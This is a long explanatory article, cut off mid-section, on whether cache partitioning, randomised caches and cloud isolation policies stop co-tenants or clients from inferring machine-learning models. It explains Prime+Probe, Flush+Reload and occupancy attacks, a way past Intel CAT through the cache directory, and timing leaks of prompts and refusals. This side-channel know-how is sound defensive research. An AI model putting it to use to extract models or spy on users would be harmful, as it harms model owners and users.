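# Does hardware isolation stop outsiders from inferring a machine-learning model in the cloud?

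## How a shared computer can reveal a model

Remote inference of a machine-learning model means learning facts about the model without physical access to the hardware that runs it. The model consists of layers of arithmetic. Its architecture is the type, order and size of the layers, and its weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that it acquired in training. Companies commonly run their models in cloud data centres, on machines that a provider rents out in portions. Running a model to answer a user's request is called serving.

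Several customers' programs can run on one physical machine. Each customer usually gets a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer, and a program called the hypervisor divides the physical machine among them. The hypervisor stops customers from reading each other's memory, but *CATalyst*, by Liu, Ge and colleagues, points out that it does not isolate them in time, so an operation can take longer because of what a neighbour is doing. An unintended signal that lets an observer learn what another program is doing is called a side channel. Hardware isolation means dividing or separating the physical parts of the machine so that neighbours cannot read or disturb one another. How well it protects a model depends on which parts remain shared. Of these parts, researchers have studied the processor's cache the longest.

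### Caches, hits and misses

A cache is a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data, so that a processor core does not have to fetch them from the much slower main memory. The core checks the cache first, and if the data is there, the access is a hit and the core continues almost immediately. If not, the access is a miss, and the core must wait for main memory.

Reading from the cache is much faster than reading from main memory. *Efficient Cache Attacks on AES, and Countermeasures* (Tromer, Osvik and Shamir, 2009) gives about 0.3 nanoseconds for a read from the innermost cache and 50 to 150 nanoseconds for a read from main memory. In *FLUSH+RELOAD*, Yarom and Falkner timed 100,000 loads of each kind on an Intel desktop processor. Nearly every load from the innermost cache took 44 clock cycles, including measurement overhead, while over 98% of loads from memory took between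 270 and 290. No load from memory took less than 200 cycles, so a single measurement on that machine could distinguish a cache hit from a miss.

Taking precise clocks away from programs does not stop them from telling cached data from uncached data. *PhotoFinish* (Hornetz, Ebert and colleagues, 2026) did this on 38 processors without reading any clock, by racing two threads. One thread made the access being tested and the other made a reference access. Each then wrote its own value to the same memory location, and the value left there showed which thread had finished last.

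Most server processors have three levels of cache. The L1 and L2 caches usually belong to one core, while the last-level cache (LLC) serves all the cores on the chip. According to *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud* (Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues, 2024), cloud providers generally don't let different customers use the same core at the same time. The LLC is therefore the cache that different customers share.

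Data enters a cache in blocks of fixed size, typically 64 bytes, and the slot that holds one block is called a cache line. The lines form groups called sets, and a block's address determines the one set that can hold it. The number of lines in a set is its number of ways. In a simple cache with S sets, W ways and lines of B bytes, the block that starts at address *a* goes to set ⌊*a*/B⌋ mod S, and the whole cache holds B × S × W bytes. When a new block must go into a full set, the hardware removes one of the blocks already there, which is called eviction.

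Real last-level caches (LLCs) are big. On the Intel Skylake-SP server processors that Zhao and colleagues describe, the LLC has up to 28 slices, each with 2,048 sets of 11 ways. The largest version has 57,344 sets and holds 38.5 MB.

### Prime+Probe on a toy cache

A cache with four sets, each holding two blocks, is enough to show how one program can monitor another through a shared cache. In this example, memory blocks are numbered from 0, and block *n* belongs in set *n* mod 4. A hit takes 40 cycles, a miss takes 280, and a full set always evicts its least recently used block. The attacker owns blocks 0 to 7. The victim owns the blocks from 8 upwards, which the attacker cannot read.

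First the attacker reads its own eight blocks in order, which fills the cache (the prime). Then it waits while the victim runs. If the victim reads block 14, that block goes into set 2, because 14 mod 4 is 2. The set is full, so the cache evicts the attacker's block 2. The attacker then reads its own blocks again and times each set (the probe). It starts with the newer block of each pair, because fetching block 2 first would evict block 6 and cause an extra miss.

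| Set | Contents after the prime | Contents after the victim reads block 14 | Probe time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 4 | 0, 4 | 80 cycles |
| 1 | 1, 5 | 1, 5 | 80 cycles |
| 2 | 2, 6 | 14, 6 | 320 cycles |
| 3 | 3, 7 | 3, 7 | 80 cycles |

The attacker now knows that the victim used some block belonging to set 2, but not which one, since blocks 10, 14 and 18 would all have left the same trace. It has also learned nothing about the block's contents. If the victim had read both 10 and 14, those reads would have evicted both of the attacker's blocks, and probing set 2 would have taken 560 cycles. The probe time therefore also gives a rough count of the blocks used, up to the number of ways.

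One round reveals little, but many rounds in a row show which sets the victim used and when. A model whose layers call the same few routines in a fixed order can leave a recognisable record. The attacker times only its own reads, which Tromer and colleagues found far less noisy than timing the victim. They used 65 milliseconds of such measurements to recover a full 128-bit key for AES, a standard cipher, from a storage-encryption program. The attack is harder on a busy cloud machine because other neighbours evict blocks too.

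The method works only if the victim's block displaces the attacker's. The partitioned cache that Daniel Page proposed in 2005 would prevent this by reserving separate parts of the cache for the two programs. Block 14 could then have displaced only the victim's own data, and the victim's read would not have changed the attacker's probe times.

### Flush+Reload needs shared memory

Flush+Reload works on memory that the attacker and victim are both allowed to read. To save space, an operating system keeps one copy of a common software library for all the programs that use it, and some hypervisors also merge any identical pages of memory, a practice called deduplication. Neither program can alter the shared copy for the other, but both can load it into the cache.

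The attacker removes one shared line from the cache, waits, and then measures how long the line takes to load. A fast load means that the victim used the line in the meantime, which brought it back into the cache. In Prime+Probe, by contrast, a slow probe indicates that the victim was active. This method is also more precise. If block 14 of the toy cache had belonged to a shared library, the attacker would have learned that the victim used block 14 itself, not just some block in set 2.

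The price is the shared page. Zhao and colleagues write that clouds disable deduplication between customers, which makes Flush+Reload inapplicable there. Prime+Probe has no such requirement. *CacheTelepathy*-style reconstruction aside, the authors of newer work choose it for that reason:

 in *ZKCache* (2026), the attacker never needs the model or any of its files in its own memory. (Cache Telepathy, an earlier attack that recovers a network's architecture, combines both methods.)

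### GPUs, prefill and decode

Large models mostly run on graphics processors, or GPUs, which have their own cache hierarchy. NVIDIA's *Programming Model* describes a GPU as many compute units, each with a private L1 cache, that share one larger L2 cache. The device memory sits behind the L2 and is separate from the host memory used by the machine's ordinary processor. A program on the ordinary processor launches small programs, called kernels, on the GPU, and serving a model requires a long sequence of these launches.

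In *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*, Alpay and Başaran (2026) measured a data-centre GPU with 142 compute units, 96 MiB of L2 cache and about 44 GiB of usable device memory. NVIDIA's *Blackwell Tuning Guide* lists 126 MB of L2 cache and up to 180 GB of memory for the newer Blackwell generation. On either chip, the L2 cache is well under one per cent of the size of the memory. A large model's weights cannot all stay in the cache, so serving the model keeps pulling new data through it, and another user on the same GPU may be using the same cache.

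A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) describes two phases in how a model answers a request. In prefill, the model processes the entire prompt in parallel and produces the first token of the answer. This phase requires heavy computation and takes longer for longer prompts. In decode, the model produces the remaining tokens one at a time. To avoid repeating work, it keeps intermediate results for earlier tokens in the KV cache, which is a data structure in memory and not a hardware cache like the L2. Longer answers require more decode steps, so an observer who can time both phases learns something about the prompt and the answer without reading either.

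### What can leak, and what it is worth

The least valuable secret is usually the model's identity. Working out which model on a known list is running is called fingerprinting. If the model is proprietary, a competitor learns what the company has deployed and little else. The identity is much more valuable when anyone can download the model's weights, because the attacker can then practise on a copy, though it will lack any private training the company added.

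A competitor who learns a model's architecture can skip the experiments that went into the design, but must still find data and pay for training. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) compares the architecture to a blueprint and notes that knowing it also makes other attacks easier, such as model inversion, which reconstructs private inputs from a model's outputs or internal behaviour.

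A working imitation is a different model that gives much the same answers. An attacker can train one on the original's replies without seeing its internal workings, and that may be all a rival business needs. Mohammadi and colleagues class this as model stealing, alongside direct copying, because both let the thief offer a similar service without the cost of training, which they put at over $100 million for a model such as GPT-4.

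The weights are the most valuable target. An attacker who has both the weights and the architecture has a complete copy of the model, and can run it in private to search for inputs that fool the original or to test whether a particular person's record was in the training data. The weights are also by far the hardest part to extract through a narrow channel. An AES key of the kind Tromer and colleagues recovered has 128 bits, while 14 billion weights of 16 bits each contain 224 billion. A channel that leaks enough to recover a key may therefore leak too little to copy a model, and evidence that an architecture leaked does not show that the weights did.

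Users' inputs and outputs do not fit on this scale, because leaking them mainly harms the users rather than the model's owner. An attacker can learn something about them without recovering the text. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, inferred how long a model's answers were and, for models whose refusals are short, whether the model had refused. A refusal suggests that someone asked for something the model treated as forbidden, which is nearly worthless to a competitor but might be useful to someone watching a particular user.

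### Three positions an attacker can hold

A co-tenant is another customer whose program runs on the same physical machine. Song and colleagues study a typical one, which has its own GPU and runs ordinary code without administrator rights. It cannot read the victim's data or the hardware's performance counters. It sends no requests to the model and can only time its own memory accesses.

A client only sends requests over the network. Yan and Zhang assume a client that can open several accounts, choose prompts freely and record when each piece of the answer arrives, but has no access to the server. Such a client can still learn what another user wrote if the serving software reuses stored results across users. A prompt that begins like another user's recent prompt gets its first token sooner, so the client can work out the other prompt by trying many beginnings.

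The operator of the host controls the hypervisor and the machine underneath it, and can ordinarily read whatever its customers keep in memory.

Hardware isolation usually means measures such as a partitioned cache or a divided GPU, which are meant to stop co-tenants. Liu and colleagues explicitly assume that customers distrust one another, everybody trusts the provider, and a virtual machine in the public cloud should be as secure as one on a private machine. Partitions do little to constrain the operator, who configures them. To protect against the operator, chip makers offer trusted execution environments, hardware-protected areas whose memory the host's software is not supposed to be able to read. Neither measure is aimed at the client, whose requests are supposed to reach the model and who gets information from its replies. When serving software reuses one user's results for another,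 both users' requests run inside a single tenant's program, so isolation between tenants does not separate them.

An attacker who is both a co-tenant and a client can send a request to start the model at a known moment and then watch the cache. This is a stronger attack than someone who is only a co-tenant or only a client could make.

### Getting onto the right machine

The attacker must get its program running on the victim's machine before it can measure anything. Zhao and colleagues list this as step zero of a cache attack in the cloud. The provider's software decides which machine runs which program, so the attacker has to influence that choice or keep trying. On services that run customers' code in short-lived containers, a program may stay on one host for only minutes or tens of minutes, and the attacker must find the right cache sets and finish measuring in that time.

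Many laboratory studies place the attacker's program and the victim's on a machine that the researchers control. This is a fair way to test whether a shared part leaks information, but it doesn't show how often an outsider could get a program onto the victim's machine to exploit the leak.

To judge any reported attack, a reader therefore needs to know which resource the two programs shared, which defence was on, what leaked, and under what conditions. In Yarom and Falkner's demonstration, the programs shared the last-level cache and a page of memory holding the code of an encryption program. The defences were separate virtual machines and a rule that neither could alter the shared page. The attack recovered, on average, 96.7% of the bits of a secret key from a single use of the key. The laboratory machine was otherwise idle, the attacker was already on it, and page sharing was switched on.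 A cloud that turns off page sharing between customers stops this attack, but the customers still share the cache, which is all that Prime+Probe needs from the hardware.

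## Cache partitioning and randomisation: what designs and simulations show

Daniel Page first worked on divided caches around 2001, when he and colleagues at the University of Bristol wanted programs to run at predictable speeds, so that an engineer could add one component to a system without changing the timing of the others. Protection against timing attacks also needs much the same property, because a program can't learn about its neighbours by timing itself if they don't affect its speed.

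In 2002 Page described theoretical attacks that used cache misses against DES, a widely used cipher. The attacks assumed that the cache started empty and that the observer could pick out cache effects in a very finely timed recording. He went on to propose countermeasures for smartcards and then, in *Partitioned Cache Architecture as a Side-Channel Defence Mechanism* (Page, 2005), moved the defence into the processor's cache. Most defences proposed by then were software changes, which in his view mainly gave the attacker more work without removing the leak.

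An ordinary cache is invisible to the programs that use it and places every block by a fixed rule. Page proposed exposing the cache to the processor, which could then reconfigure it during operation to suit each application. He thought this could improve speed as well as security. The proposal was an early one, and *Partitioned caches redux* (2015), a blog post apparently by the same author, later calls it "admittedly quite speculative".

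In 2007 Zhenghong Wang and Ruby Lee proposed two caches, each using a strategy that designers still follow. Their partition-locked cache let a program lock its lines so that no other program could evict them. Their random permutation cache allowed evictions but scrambled which set each one affected, so an attacker could learn little from seeing one. A later analysis found weaknesses in both and suggested fixes. The LLC matters most in a cloud, but Liu and colleagues note that the early hardware designs were aimed at the L1 cache.

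### The argument for partitioning

The case for partitioning is short enough to write out in full.

1. Prime+Probe works only if the victim's memory accesses evict the attacker's data.
2. One program can evict another's data only from a slot that both of them may fill.
3. A partitioned cache gives every program its own slots, and no slot belongs to two programs.
4. Therefore the victim's accesses cannot evict the attacker's data, and Prime+Probe reveals nothing.

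Partitioning the toy cache by ways would give the attacker one slot in each set and the victim the other. Block 14 would then go into the victim's slot, and each of the attacker's four blocks would take 40 cycles to read, whether or not the victim ran.

The conclusion follows from the premises whatever the victim computes and however long the attacker tries. This is better assurance than a list of failed attacks, and it also explains why partitioning has spread beyond CPUs. For example, NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature gives each part of a divided GPU its own L2 cache slices.

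But the argument covers only evictions. An attacker might also notice a hit on a line that both programs use, or infer something from the cache's records of recent use. It might notice its partition shrinking when the system gives more room to a busy neighbour. *Partitioned Tags, Shared Data* (Ramkrishnan, McCamant and colleagues, 2026) mentions a design called SecDCP, which resizes partitions in a one-way scheme so that their size does not become a signal. Programs also compete for bandwidth to the cache and main memory, and for parts of the processor outside the cache.

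### Cache Allocation Technology and CATalyst

Intel brought cache partitioning to ordinary servers in 2014 with Cache Allocation Technology (CAT). It designed CAT for performance, so an operator might use it to stop one program from filling the whole LLC. Liu and colleagues describe how CAT worked on the Haswell server processors of the time. Software defined up to four classes of service and gave each a bitmap of the ways it could fill. Each class had to have at least two ways, and they had to be adjacent. Each core then ran under one of the classes.

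CAT only restricts where new data may go after a miss, so a program can still hit on a line in another program's ways. Kiriansky, Lebedev and colleagues point out in *DAWG* that an attacker who shares a page of memory with the victim can therefore still use Flush+Reload as if the partition did not exist. This gap matters more for programs that run under one operating system and use the same libraries than for cloud customers, because providers generally don't let customers share pages.

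Four classes are far too few for a cloud server, which may run many more virtual machines. CATalyst, which Liu and colleagues built, avoids this limit by using CAT to make just two partitions. Ordinary programs share the larger one. When the machine starts, the hypervisor loads a pool of memory pages into the smaller one and prevents their eviction. A virtual machine can request a few of these secure pages when it launches, and its programs can move sensitive code or data into them. Reads from a secure page always hit in the LLC, so they take the same time and leave no trace for a neighbour to measure. No two virtual machines get the same secure page, which also rules out Flush+Reload on those pages.

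CATalyst ran on a real Intel server under the Xen hypervisor, not in a simulator, and slowed programs by an average of 0.7% in one standard benchmark suite and 0.5% in another. Its secure partition is small for a machine-learning model, however. The smallest holds 64 pages per core, and Liu and colleagues estimate that a busy cloud server might run 16 virtual machines per core, which leaves four pages, or 16 KB, for each. The lookup tables for AES fit easily, at 8 KB, but a single 1,024 by 1,024 matrix of 16-bit weights takes up 2 MB, or 512 pages. A model's owner could perhaps protect the short stretch of code that does the multiplication, but the weights would have to stay in the common partition, where a neighbour can still use Prime+Probe to see which cache sets they occupy.

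Other researchers doubted from the start that a performance feature could be relied on for security. *Partitioned caches redux* notes that, according to Intel's technical documentation, power management may override CAT settings. The post suggests that an attacker might then be able to make the processor drop the partition, but it does not demonstrate this.

Wieczorkiewicz, Branco and Lee (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Intel's CAT as a Side-Channel Mitigation Technology*, demonstrated a way past the partition. Many-core server processors use a shared table, the cache directory, to record which core's private caches hold a given line. When the directory drops an entry to make room for another, the line it tracks must also leave the private caches. CAT divides the LLC's data among programs but leaves the directory shared, so one core can still evict data from another core's private caches.

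Wieczorkiewicz and colleagues ran two virtual machines on a Skylake server with an 11-way LLC, giving seven ways to one machine and four to the other. The machines passed messages through the directory at about 30 kilobits per second with 4% errors, and the partition made no significant difference to the quality or speed of the channel. Because the two machines cooperated, this was a covert channel. It shows that the partition leaks, but not that an attacker could read an unwilling victim. The researchers also tested a plain division of the ways, not CATalyst's secure pages. Even so, Intel confirmed to them that it does not intend CAT as a protection against LLC side channels.

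The argument for partitioning assumes that no two programs share a slot. That assumption was false on that machine because directory entries are also slots, and both programs could fill them. The result therefore does not refute the argument, but anyone who relies on the argument has to check the assumption for every structure involved in a memory access, and chip makers do not publish all of those structures.

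### Hits and replacement state

DAWG, which Kiriansky and colleagues proposed in 2018, is a more thorough version of way partitioning. Each group of programs that trust one another forms a protection domain, and the hardware stores a bitmap of ways for each domain. Unlike CAT, DAWG checks the bitmap on hits as well as misses. A program therefore cannot hit on a line cached by another domain and has to load a copy into its own domain's ways.

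It also closes a leak that remains even when two programs share no cache lines. A cache stores a few bits about recent use to determine which block to evict from a full set. In a common scheme for a four-way set, one bit points to the pair of ways that has gone unused for longer, and each pair has its own bit that points to one of its two ways. The hardware follows these bits to the block it evicts.

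Suppose the attacker owns ways 0, 1 and 2 and the victim owns way 3. The attacker uses ways 0 and 1, which leaves the top replacement bit pointing to the other pair, so the attacker's next new block will replace whatever is in way 2. If the victim now touches way 3, the top bit points back to ways 0 and 1, and the attacker's next block replaces something there instead. By timing accesses to its own blocks afterwards, the attacker can tell which one was replaced, and so whether the victim was active, even though the victim never displaced any of the attacker's data. DAWG prevents this by isolating each domain's replacement bits.

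Kiriansky and colleagues evaluated DAWG's overhead in simulation and on real hardware, and call it reasonable. They say DAWG does not address contention for slices of the LLC, banks of the L2 cache, the network that links the cores, memory bandwidth, branch predictors, TLBs (the small caches of recent address translations) or arithmetic units within a core. They believe the same technique would also work for the stored state of TLBs and branch predictors, but bandwidth is different because it has no slots to divide. The operating system must also relax the protection in a few routines that resize domains or move data between them.

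### Running out of ways

Partitioning a cache by ways can isolate only as many customers as the cache has ways. A 32 MB cache with 16 ways can give 16 customers one 2 MB way each, but has no way left for a seventeenth. A server processor may have 64 or more cores.

The sixteen who do get a partition also face problems. With only one way, each block can go in only one slot, so two blocks that belong in the same set keep evicting each other even if the rest of the partition is empty. The smallest partition is also 2 MB, of which the AES tables would use only 0.4%.

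Dividing the cache by sets avoids the ceiling. A 4 KB memory page covers 64 consecutive lines, and so 64 sets, which gives this cache 512 separate groups of sets. An operating system can give each customer only pages that fall in certain groups. This method, called page colouring, needs no new hardware, but it ties each customer's share of the cache to their share of memory, so a customer who wants half of the cache has to take half of the machine's memory. Page colouring also does not work with the 2 MB pages that cloud servers rely on for speed, because each one covers all 32,768 sets.

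*Bespoke Cache Enclaves* (Saileshwar, Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2021) keeps the 512 groups but removes their link with memory. It changes the hardware that turns an address into a set number. A hash function first spreads a program's lines evenly over the groups assigned to it, however many there are. A small table then translates each of those groups into its real position in the cache, which can be anywhere. The translation always takes two cycles, because all programs share this hardware and a variable delay would itself be a side channel.

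With this design, the example cache supports up to 512 isolated partitions of 64 KB. It runs about 1% slower on average than an ordinary shared cache and needs less than 2% more storage. In one case study, where programs could have partitions that matched their needs, the design was up to 40% faster than DAWG. But the cache does not get any bigger, so if 100 customers each want an equal partition, each gets five groups, or 320 KB, less than a sixth of the size of the 1,024-by-1,024 matrix.

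Some designs limit the loss of cache space by protecting only the programs that ask for it. *HybCache* (2019) protects only isolated programs and leaves the others with normal cache behaviour. *Chunked-Cache* lets a program in a trusted execution environment reserve part of the cache for its exclusive use when needed. Both suit a cipher, which is a small part of a computer's work. A server that does little except run a model would need the protection all the time and for most of its memory.

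### Data that two programs both write

Strict partitioning also handles shared writable memory badly, and Ramkrishnan and colleagues blame this for keeping it out of ordinary operating systems. Two programs that don't trust each other may still need to write to the same memory, such as a lock or the head of a message queue. Under DAWG-style partitioning, each would hold its own copy in its own cache ways. Whenever one program writes, the hardware must invalidate the other's copy, which the other program can detect because its next read is slow. The simplest remedy is to forbid such sharing, which is in effect what DAWG does, but this rules out a lot of normal software.

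The SCP design partitions the cache's tags, which record the addresses of cached lines, but keeps the data in one shared pool. The pool has as many places for data as there are tags, so one program's demand never forces out another's data. If a program looks for a line that only another program has cached, the hardware links it to the existing copy but delays the reply until a fetch from main memory would have finished. For pages that both programs write to, the system counts the events that could leak information. After 100 such events within a millisecond, the prototype starts sending every write straight to the last-level cache (LLC), which hides the difference in timing.

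Ramkrishnan and colleagues tested SCP in gem5, a widely used processor simulator. Prime+Probe and Flush+Reload attacks did no better than random guessing. SCP ran within 0.3% of DAWG's speed on every benchmark completed and needed extra storage equal to 2.8% of the LLC. The worst slowdown was 23%, in a stress test made up almost entirely of writes to common data.

Two cloud customers rarely share writable memory, so this problem doesn't explain why clouds don't use strict partitioning. But SCP shows that researchers were still repairing the basic scheme in 2026. Its threat model, much like DAWG's, leaves out the memory bus, the TLB and the links between cores.

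### Randomised caches

A randomised cache lets programs compete for the same slots but hides where each block goes, using a placement function that depends on a secret key. To watch one set of an ordinary cache, an attacker needs an eviction set, which is a group of its own blocks that all belong in that set. In the toy cache, blocks 2 and 6 form an eviction set for set 2, and the attacker can find them from the block numbers alone. With a randomised cache, the attacker no longer knows which of its blocks belong in the same set, or which of the victim's blocks they would collide with.

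An attacker can still try to find out by experiment which blocks share a set. If loading one group of blocks always makes another block slow to access, they probably share a set, and with enough trials the attacker can assemble an eviction set without learning the key. CEASER, an early design for large caches, therefore changes its key from time to time and gradually moves the cached data to its new places. In 2019 Moinuddin Qureshi, who had designed CEASER, found a faster way to build eviction sets, which CEASER's key changes were too slow to counter, and proposed CEASER-S to replace it. Wang, Kosak and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Caches in Hardware*, explain that CEASER-S typically divides the cache into two parts with separate keyed functions and puts each new line in one of them at random. Two blocks that collide in one part will probably not collide in the other, so an eviction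 set works only some of the time.

ScatterCache goes further and computes a different set number for each way. In a 16-way cache, each address then has 16 possible places scattered across the cache, and hardly any other address has the same 16. SassCache builds on ScatterCache and also confines each security domain to a subset of the places. This gives it some of the isolation of a partition, but also some of the loss of space.

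MIRAGE is designed to eliminate collisions. Like SCP, it separates tags from data, and it has spare tags, so one is almost always free for a new line. To make room for data, the cache evicts a line chosen at random from the entire cache, so the eviction carries no information about the address that caused it. Ramkrishnan and colleagues put the extra storage MIRAGE needs at 19.3%.

The security of a randomised cache depends on an estimate of how many trials an attacker needs, and better attack methods can lower that number, as happened with CEASER. Wang and colleagues cite seven studies that found weaknesses in randomised designs or proposed fixes. Faster search methods do not weaken a correctly built partition, although its guarantee can fail if the designers overlooked a shared structure.

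### Measuring how much cache a victim uses

Even a perfectly randomised cache has a finite size, and an attacker can measure how much of it the victim is using. In an occupancy attack, the attacker fills the whole cache with its own lines, waits, and counts how many have been evicted. The attacker does not need an eviction set or any knowledge of where data is stored. Saileshwar and colleagues describe how one web page used this method to recognise the site open in another browser tab. The page recorded the number of evicted lines in each period and compared the resulting curve with a collection of known curves. A later version of the attack did not need JavaScript.

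For a cache like MIRAGE, which evicts at random, a short calculation gives the size of the signal. Say the cache has *N* lines and the attacker has filled it. Each new line that the victim loads has a chance of 1/*N* of evicting any particular line. After *k* loads, that line is still there with probability (1 − 1/*N*)^*k*, so the expected share of the cache that the attacker loses is

1 − (1 − 1/*N*)^*k* ≈ 1 − e^(−*k*/*N*).

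A 32 MB cache has *N* = 524,288 lines. The table applies the formula to the AES tables and to square matrices of 16-bit weights, assuming that the victim reads everything once and the attacker reloads nothing meanwhile.

| What the victim reads | Size | Lines loaded | Share of the attacker's lines lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES lookup tables | 8 KB | 128 | 0.02% |
| 1,024 × 1,024 weights | 2 MB | 32,768 | 6.1% |
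| 4,096 × 4,096 weights | 32 MB | 524,288 | 63.2% |
| 8,192 × 8,192 weights | 128 MB | 2,097,152 | 98.2% |

A neural network is thus a much larger target for this attack than a cipher. Small layers of different sizes produce clearly different counts. Very large layers all empty the cache almost completely, so their counts are similar, though an attacker could still tell how long each layer lasts. Checking half a million lines one after another, at the toy cache's 40 cycles each, takes about 21 million cycles, or 7 milliseconds on a 3 GHz processor. That may be fast enough to recognise a model from a known list by how its activity changes over time, but it is too slow to see individual memory accesses.

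Partitioning stops the attack as long as the partitions don't change size, because the attacker can fill and measure only its own partition. Nobody seriously disputes that randomisation alone leaks some information through occupancy, but there is disagreement about how much. *Yet Another Mirage of Breaking MIRAGE* (2025) accepts that every randomised cache without explicit partitions has this leak, and points out that MIRAGE's designers never claimed otherwise. Researchers had reported recovering a complete 128-bit AES key from a MIRAGE cache within a few hours by relating the attacker's timings to guesses about the key, but the 2025 paper rejects that result.

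Chakraborty, Mishra and colleagues presented the result at the USENIX Security conference and summarise the objections to it in *Addendum* (2025). Their critics say that the size of the L1 cache affects how well the attack works, and that the key no longer leaks when the simulated MIRAGE uses a random seed to choose evictions. If the critics are right, the key leaked because of a detail of the simulation rather than MIRAGE's design. The dispute matters less to someone protecting a model, because recovering an AES key requires telling apart accesses to a few cache lines, which is about the hardest task for an occupancy attack. Detecting which of several large models is running should be far easier.

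Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that no randomised cache yet matches the efficiency of an ordinary last-level cache while resisting both Prime+Probe and occupancy attacks. Kelemework's *INTERFACE* (2023) tries to block both kinds of attack by combining partitioning with random placement. Ramkrishnan and colleagues put INTERFACE's extra storage at 7.4% but list it among the designs that leak with some probability.

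### Costs that simulators missed

Researchers usually simulate secure caches rather than build them, to estimate how fast programs would run. Simulation is slow, and Wang and colleagues note that such simulations usually cover a few billion instructions or fewer, which a real processor executes in seconds.

Wang and colleagues wrote complete hardware descriptions of CEASER-S, ScatterCache, SassCache and MIRAGE. They ran an open-source multi-core processor on a reconfigurable chip, with each design in turn as its last-level cache. This let them start Linux and run standard benchmarks in full, at an average of 290 billion instructions each.

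Earlier proposals focused on the time needed to compute the keyed function and spread it over several clock cycles to keep the processor's clock fast, but this was not enough. ScatterCache lost only about 1% of its clock speed, but MIRAGE lost 35%, because finding and removing a random line requires a chain of lookups that must all fit into one cycle. After a redesign, none of the three slower caches was more than 10% below the normal clock speed, but the changes meant longer waits or less work in parallel.

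The processors also completed fewer instructions per cycle, by up to 5% on general programs and 11% on memory-heavy graph-processing programs. Wang and colleagues reproduced most of the loss by adding three cycles of delay to an ordinary cache, so extra misses were not the main reason. The chip area grew by 1% to 14%.

They left out purely partitioned caches, so there is no equally careful figure for those. The 1% slowdown of Bespoke Cache Enclaves and the 0.3% gap between SCP and DAWG may well be accurate. But Bespoke Cache Enclaves adds two cycles of translation to every access. SCP makes the hardware follow a pointer from tag to data, a step like the one that slowed the clock in MIRAGE. Until someone builds both designs, these figures are best read as lower estimates of the slowdown.

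### A neural network as the victim

The usual victim in this research is a cipher. Ramkrishnan and colleagues give AES table lookups as the standard example of what an attacker wants to see. Chakraborty and colleagues list tests of covert channels, AES key recovery and process fingerprinting. Fingerprinting is the closest of these to identifying which model is running, but none of the three tests targeted a neural network.

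The many successful attacks on cipher keys are poor evidence that a cache could leak a neural network's weights, but rather better evidence that it could leak the network's architecture. AES uses its key to decide which table entries to read, so a record of the reads reveals the key. An ordinary network layer reads all its weights in the same order whatever their values, unless the software skips zeros, so the pattern of reads depends on the architecture, meaning the size and order of the layers.

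A model with 14 billion 16-bit weights takes up 28 GB, over 800 times the capacity of the 32 MB cache. If it runs on an ordinary processor, almost every read of a weight will go to main memory, however large its partition. The partition keeps a neighbour from seeing this traffic in the cache, but the traffic still uses memory bandwidth that the two share. Saileshwar and colleagues leave bandwidth out of their threat model because they judge its effects to be brief, small and easily lost in noise. That is sensible for a cipher that touches a few kilobytes, but much less obviously right for a model that reads gigabytes in the same order for every token, since an attacker can average over thousands of repetitions.

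Simulations are short, which may be part of the reason so few people have checked. A model of this size performs about 14 billion multiplications for each token. Even if the processor does 16 of them with one instruction, a simulation of a few billion instructions would end after a handful of tokens, long before an attacker had seen a complete answer. The hardware that Wang and colleagues built can run programs a hundred times longer, but they used it to measure speed, power and area, and did not test attacks.

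## What cloud providers say they isolate and what has been proved

Amazon and Microsoft separate their cloud customers mainly by controlling who may use which core and which page of memory, and both describe these rules in public documents. These documents show what the providers intend, and a customer can check some of this from inside a rented machine, but they do not measure what leaks. A mathematical proof is stronger because its conclusion holds wherever its assumptions do. Since June 2026, Amazon has also rented out machines whose isolation software comes with such a proof.

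### What AWS customers share

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out virtual machines, called instances, through its EC2 service. They run on the Nitro System, which combines a small hypervisor with separate cards for storage and networking. *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*, a chapter of the Nitro security white paper (AWS, February 2024), describes the rules for how instances share hardware.

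Fixed-performance instances keep the same cores and memory for as long as they run. AWS's example, a c5.4xlarge, has eight cores and 32 GiB of memory. Each core runs two threads, so the instance has 16 virtual CPUs. No other customer's program runs on those cores. The hypervisor also doesn't merge identical memory pages across instances, so Flush+Reload has no shared page to exploit.

Burstable instances are cheaper and suit programs that are idle most of the time. AWS can assign more of them to a machine than it has cores for, so two customers may use the same core one after the other. The hypervisor clears the core's leftover state at each switch, and an instance may resume on a different core. Customers can pay for Dedicated Instances or a Dedicated Host to keep other customers off the machine.

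| Resource | Fixed-performance instance | Burstable instance | Dedicated Host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Not shared | Customers take turns | No other customer |
| L1 and L2 cache | Not shared, except the L2 on the A1 type | Customers take turns, with state cleared between them | No other customer |
| Last-level cache | Shared on some sizes | Shared on some sizes | No other customer |
| Memory pages | Not shared | Not shared, but a physical page can pass from one customer to another | No other customer |
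| Whole host | Shared unless the instance fills it | Shared | No other customer |

The A1 type is an exception because its L2 cache is also its last-level cache.

On most other types the last-level cache is an L3, and AWS says that some instance sizes can share some of its lines "non-simultaneously". Prime+Probe needs only this kind of sharing. A cache line holds one block at a time, so two programs with separate memory can only ever use it in turn. In the toy cache, the victim's block 14 and the attacker's block 2 were never in the same slot at the same moment, and the attack worked because one replaced the other.

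AWS also argues that most processor side-channel attacks to date relied on two programs sharing a core and targeted the L1 cache. This is a good reason to isolate cores first, but it is little evidence of how hard the L3 cache is to attack when programs no longer share a core.

Dedicated cores and partitioned caches stop different leaks. DAWG partitions the cache but does not protect a core's branch predictors, TLBs or arithmetic units. Dedicated cores do protect these, because an attacker who never runs on the victim's core cannot use them. Neither measure stops leaks through the network between cores or through memory bandwidth, which the AWS chapter does not discuss.

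It does not discuss the cache directory either. Wieczorkiewicz and colleagues used the directory of an Intel server processor to evict data from another core's private caches. On a processor with a similar weakness, another customer on the same machine could evict data from an L1 or L2 cache even though, as AWS says, that cache belongs to one customer alone.

### Working out whether the L3 is shared

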